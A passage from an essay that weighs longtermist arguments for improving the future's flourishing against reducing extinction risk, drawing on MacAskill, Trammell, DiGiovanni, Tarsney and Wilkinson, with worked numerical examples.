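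Their case for neglectedness starts with how much people will pay to stay alive. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. Across the whole population, avoiding a one in a thousand chance that everyone dies would then be worth over $1 trillion. There is no comparable demand for preventing people in other galaxies from making some subtle moral error. In the debate that Tremlett hosted, Tremlett and another participant doubted the trillion-dollar figure, since agencies designed the $10 million to compare small safety projects, and governments spend very different amounts per life in practice. But the basic comparison doesn't depend on that figure, because most people plainly care more about not dying than about the ethics of distant galaxies.

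The same fact makes flourishing harder to work on. You can win support for preventing a pandemic by showing people that they might die in it, but you can't make them care about digital minds that don't exist yet in a comparable way. One company or country can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, while rules about AI rights or space usually need many governments to agree. Some people will also oppose these rules because they would lose out under them. In the forum's *Discussion Thread* on the same debate, one voter sided with preventing extinction mainly because they doubted that anyone can do much to improve the future.

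MacAskill's best reply is that work on AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago, when almost nobody could get a job or a grant to do it. He admits he was sceptical himself. Researchers made it tractable by starting with small versions of the problem, and he wants people to do the same for flourishing, for example by working on rules for who may mine asteroids before anyone has to decide who owns a galaxy. The comparison is encouraging, but alignment researchers can test their methods on today's models and see them fail, while someone who drafts a rule for asteroid mining may never find out whether it helped. There may also be too little time for the work to help before superintelligence arrives, as MacAskill and Trammell accept.

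There is one more complication, and it favours flourishing. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The averages are still 10% and 20%. But if you prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that you are in the badly run world is

0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%,

so the future you have saved has an expected value of only 1.9%. Removing every risk to survival would then add 0.38 points instead of 2. MacAskill and Trammell invented these numbers, and they mention that some correlations could run the other way. Still, it seems reasonable to expect a civilisation that nearly destroyed itself to be worse than average at other things.

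### Will the future be good on balance?

All of this assumes that F is positive. If it were −5%, making survival more likely would make things worse. One commenter on MacAskill's summary thinks F could realistically be negative, because most wild animals may have bad lives and people may create digital minds to use them. The commenter concludes that trying to improve the future is safer than trying to make survival more likely.

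MacAskill doubts that wild animals will matter much to the total. The sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so he expects our solar system alone to hold over a billion times as many digital beings as wild animals. If he is right, the sign of F depends almost entirely on how those beings live.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that the worst possible futures are worse than the best ones are good, but that the best are much more likely. His main reason for optimism is that people often pursue good things, such as happiness or beauty, for their own sake, while hardly anyone pursues misery for its own sake. Sadists are rare, and even very selfish people usually want something pleasant for themselves.

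Most great harms are by-products. People who buy cheap chicken don't want chickens to suffer, but the chickens suffer anyway. People also cause some suffering on purpose as a means to something else, for example in punishment, revenge and war. So the fact that few people want misery is a good reason to expect little deliberate torture, but a much weaker reason to expect little suffering.

MacAskill's argument does better if deliberate goods are much more intense than accidental harms. Suppose people devote a share g of all resources to creating the best lives they can, worth 1 per unit of resources. The other resources go to ordinary work and industry, which cause an average of h units of suffering as a by-product. The total is

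g − (1 − g) × h,

which is positive as long as h is less than g/(1 − g). If people devote 10% of resources to creating excellent lives, the by-products would have to be about a ninth as bad as those lives are good to cancel them out. If people devote only 1%, about a hundredth would be enough.

This makes the disagreement more precise but doesn't settle it. If the best lives are many times better than ordinary ones, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think, then h is probably small and a few altruists could outweigh much careless harm. If the minds that do the work feel nothing, h is zero. But if fear is a cheap way to motivate digital workers, h could be large, and the people who profit might not notice or care.

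It is also hard to know which actions would improve F. Replying to the commenter who called flourishing the safer bet, Ben West pointed out that giving digital beings rights might protect them from harm but could also leave humans outnumbered and powerless. He thought preventing human extinction often looks like one of the most robust things anyone can do. The first commenter was content with a world of happy digital beings in which humans had lost power, so the two disagreed about which futures are good as well as how to reach one.

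### Deciding later

If nobody can tell whether the future will be good, it may seem best to survive and let wiser people decide, because extinction is permanent and survivors could still choose not to settle space or not to create digital minds. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) includes this argument. It also argues that future people will probably care at least a little about others, and that even weak concern could do a lot of good when helping requires little sacrifice. A surviving civilisation could also relieve suffering it didn't cause, such as that of wild animals.

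In his 2021 critique of their essay, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that waiting preserves a valuable option to stop only if people would use it when they should. But the futures that turn out badly mostly have people in charge who are cruel, careless or unable to coordinate, and such people are unlikely to decide to end their own civilisation's expansion. The people who would make that decision well will mostly live in futures that are going well anyway.

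A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1, and that people in a bad future can stop it early and get 0 instead. If q is the chance that they do, the expected value is

0.5 − 0.5 × (1 − q) = 0.5q.

If people in bad futures are as wise as everyone else and stop 80% of the time, survival is worth 0.4. If they stop only 5% of the time, survival is worth 0.025, and a slightly higher chance of a bad future would make its value negative.

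DiGiovanni's objection seems right about futures that are bad because of their rulers' values. It is weaker when decent people make an honest mistake, such as creating millions of digital workers before anyone knows that they suffer. Those people might well stop once they knew. The option of deciding later is therefore worth more if the main danger is moral ignorance than if it is cruelty or competition, though it is worth little if the mistake has become permanent.

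### Can anyone predict this?

Some people reject any attempt to estimate how good the future will be. One agnostic reply to *What We Owe the Future* argues that MacAskill's claim about intentions applies only to beings with minds like ours. People will probably learn to redesign their minds, and each redesign will influence the next. For example, people might make themselves less anxious but accidentally more impulsive, and then choose the next change more impulsively. After thousands of changes, nobody today could predict what their descendants would want. Similarly, a forecaster in the 1600s would have expected technology to stay much as it was, and would have been wrong for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

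This objection is strong if values keep drifting, but weaker if people lock their values in soon after AI arrives, because the intentions that matter would then be those of people alive this century, and we know quite a lot about them. The agnostic has no idea how good most futures would be, but thinks one in which technology stagnates would probably be mildly good. That is a slight reason for optimism, though perhaps not an important one.

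The philosopher Christian Tarsney models a related problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Suppose you put the world into a better state, but each year there is a small chance r that an unforeseeable event wipes out the difference. The chance that your effect lasts for t years is about e^(−rt), so it lasts for 1/r years on average. If r is one in a thousand, that is 1,000 years, which is far shorter than the lifetime of a galaxy.

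But you probably aren't certain about r. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that the world is extremely stable and r is only one in a hundred million. The average duration then rises to about a million years, and nearly all of it comes from that 1%. Tarsney's own models give similarly mixed results. The case for trying to influence the far future looks strong for someone who maximises expected value, but on some reasonable assumptions it depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical amounts of value. Many people think it is unreasonable to let such small probabilities decide what to do.

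Andreas Mogensen, another philosopher, raised the same worry with MacAskill in the debate that Tremlett hosted. Extinction is permanent, he argued, but improvements to values and institutions could easily fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that he considers extinction this century clearly less likely than lock-in, and that today's choices can also matter by affecting a later lock-in. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. The case for working on flourishing depends heavily on which of them is right, and neither could offer much more than a judgement.

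Hayden Wilkinson goes further in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2022), where he argues that the future may not have an expected value at all. To see how that could happen, imagine tossing a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the prize is 2ⁿ/n dollars, which you win if n is odd and lose if n is even. The chance of taking exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so the possible outcomes contribute

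1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

to the expected value. Added in this order, they come to about 0.69. But if you add the same numbers in a different order, you can make the total anything you like, and nothing about the game makes one order correct. So the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson thinks our evidence about the future may support a similar distribution. It would if the probability of extremely good and extremely bad futures falls too slowly as they become more extreme, so that both ends contribute without limit to the expected value. MacAskill's scale wouldn't prevent this, because the best feasible future, worth 1, is only at the 99.99th percentile, and futures beyond it can be worth far more. An estimate such as 10% would then be meaningless rather than merely uncertain.

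Moral views that put both an upper and a lower limit on value avoid the problem, because the extremes can contribute only a limited amount. Wilkinson's argument is a problem mainly for views on which value adds up, and those are the views that make the future look furthest from its potential. He thinks their defenders could still judge which options are better by using a stronger rule than ordinary expected value. But they would have to defend that rule before relying on any of the multiplications above.
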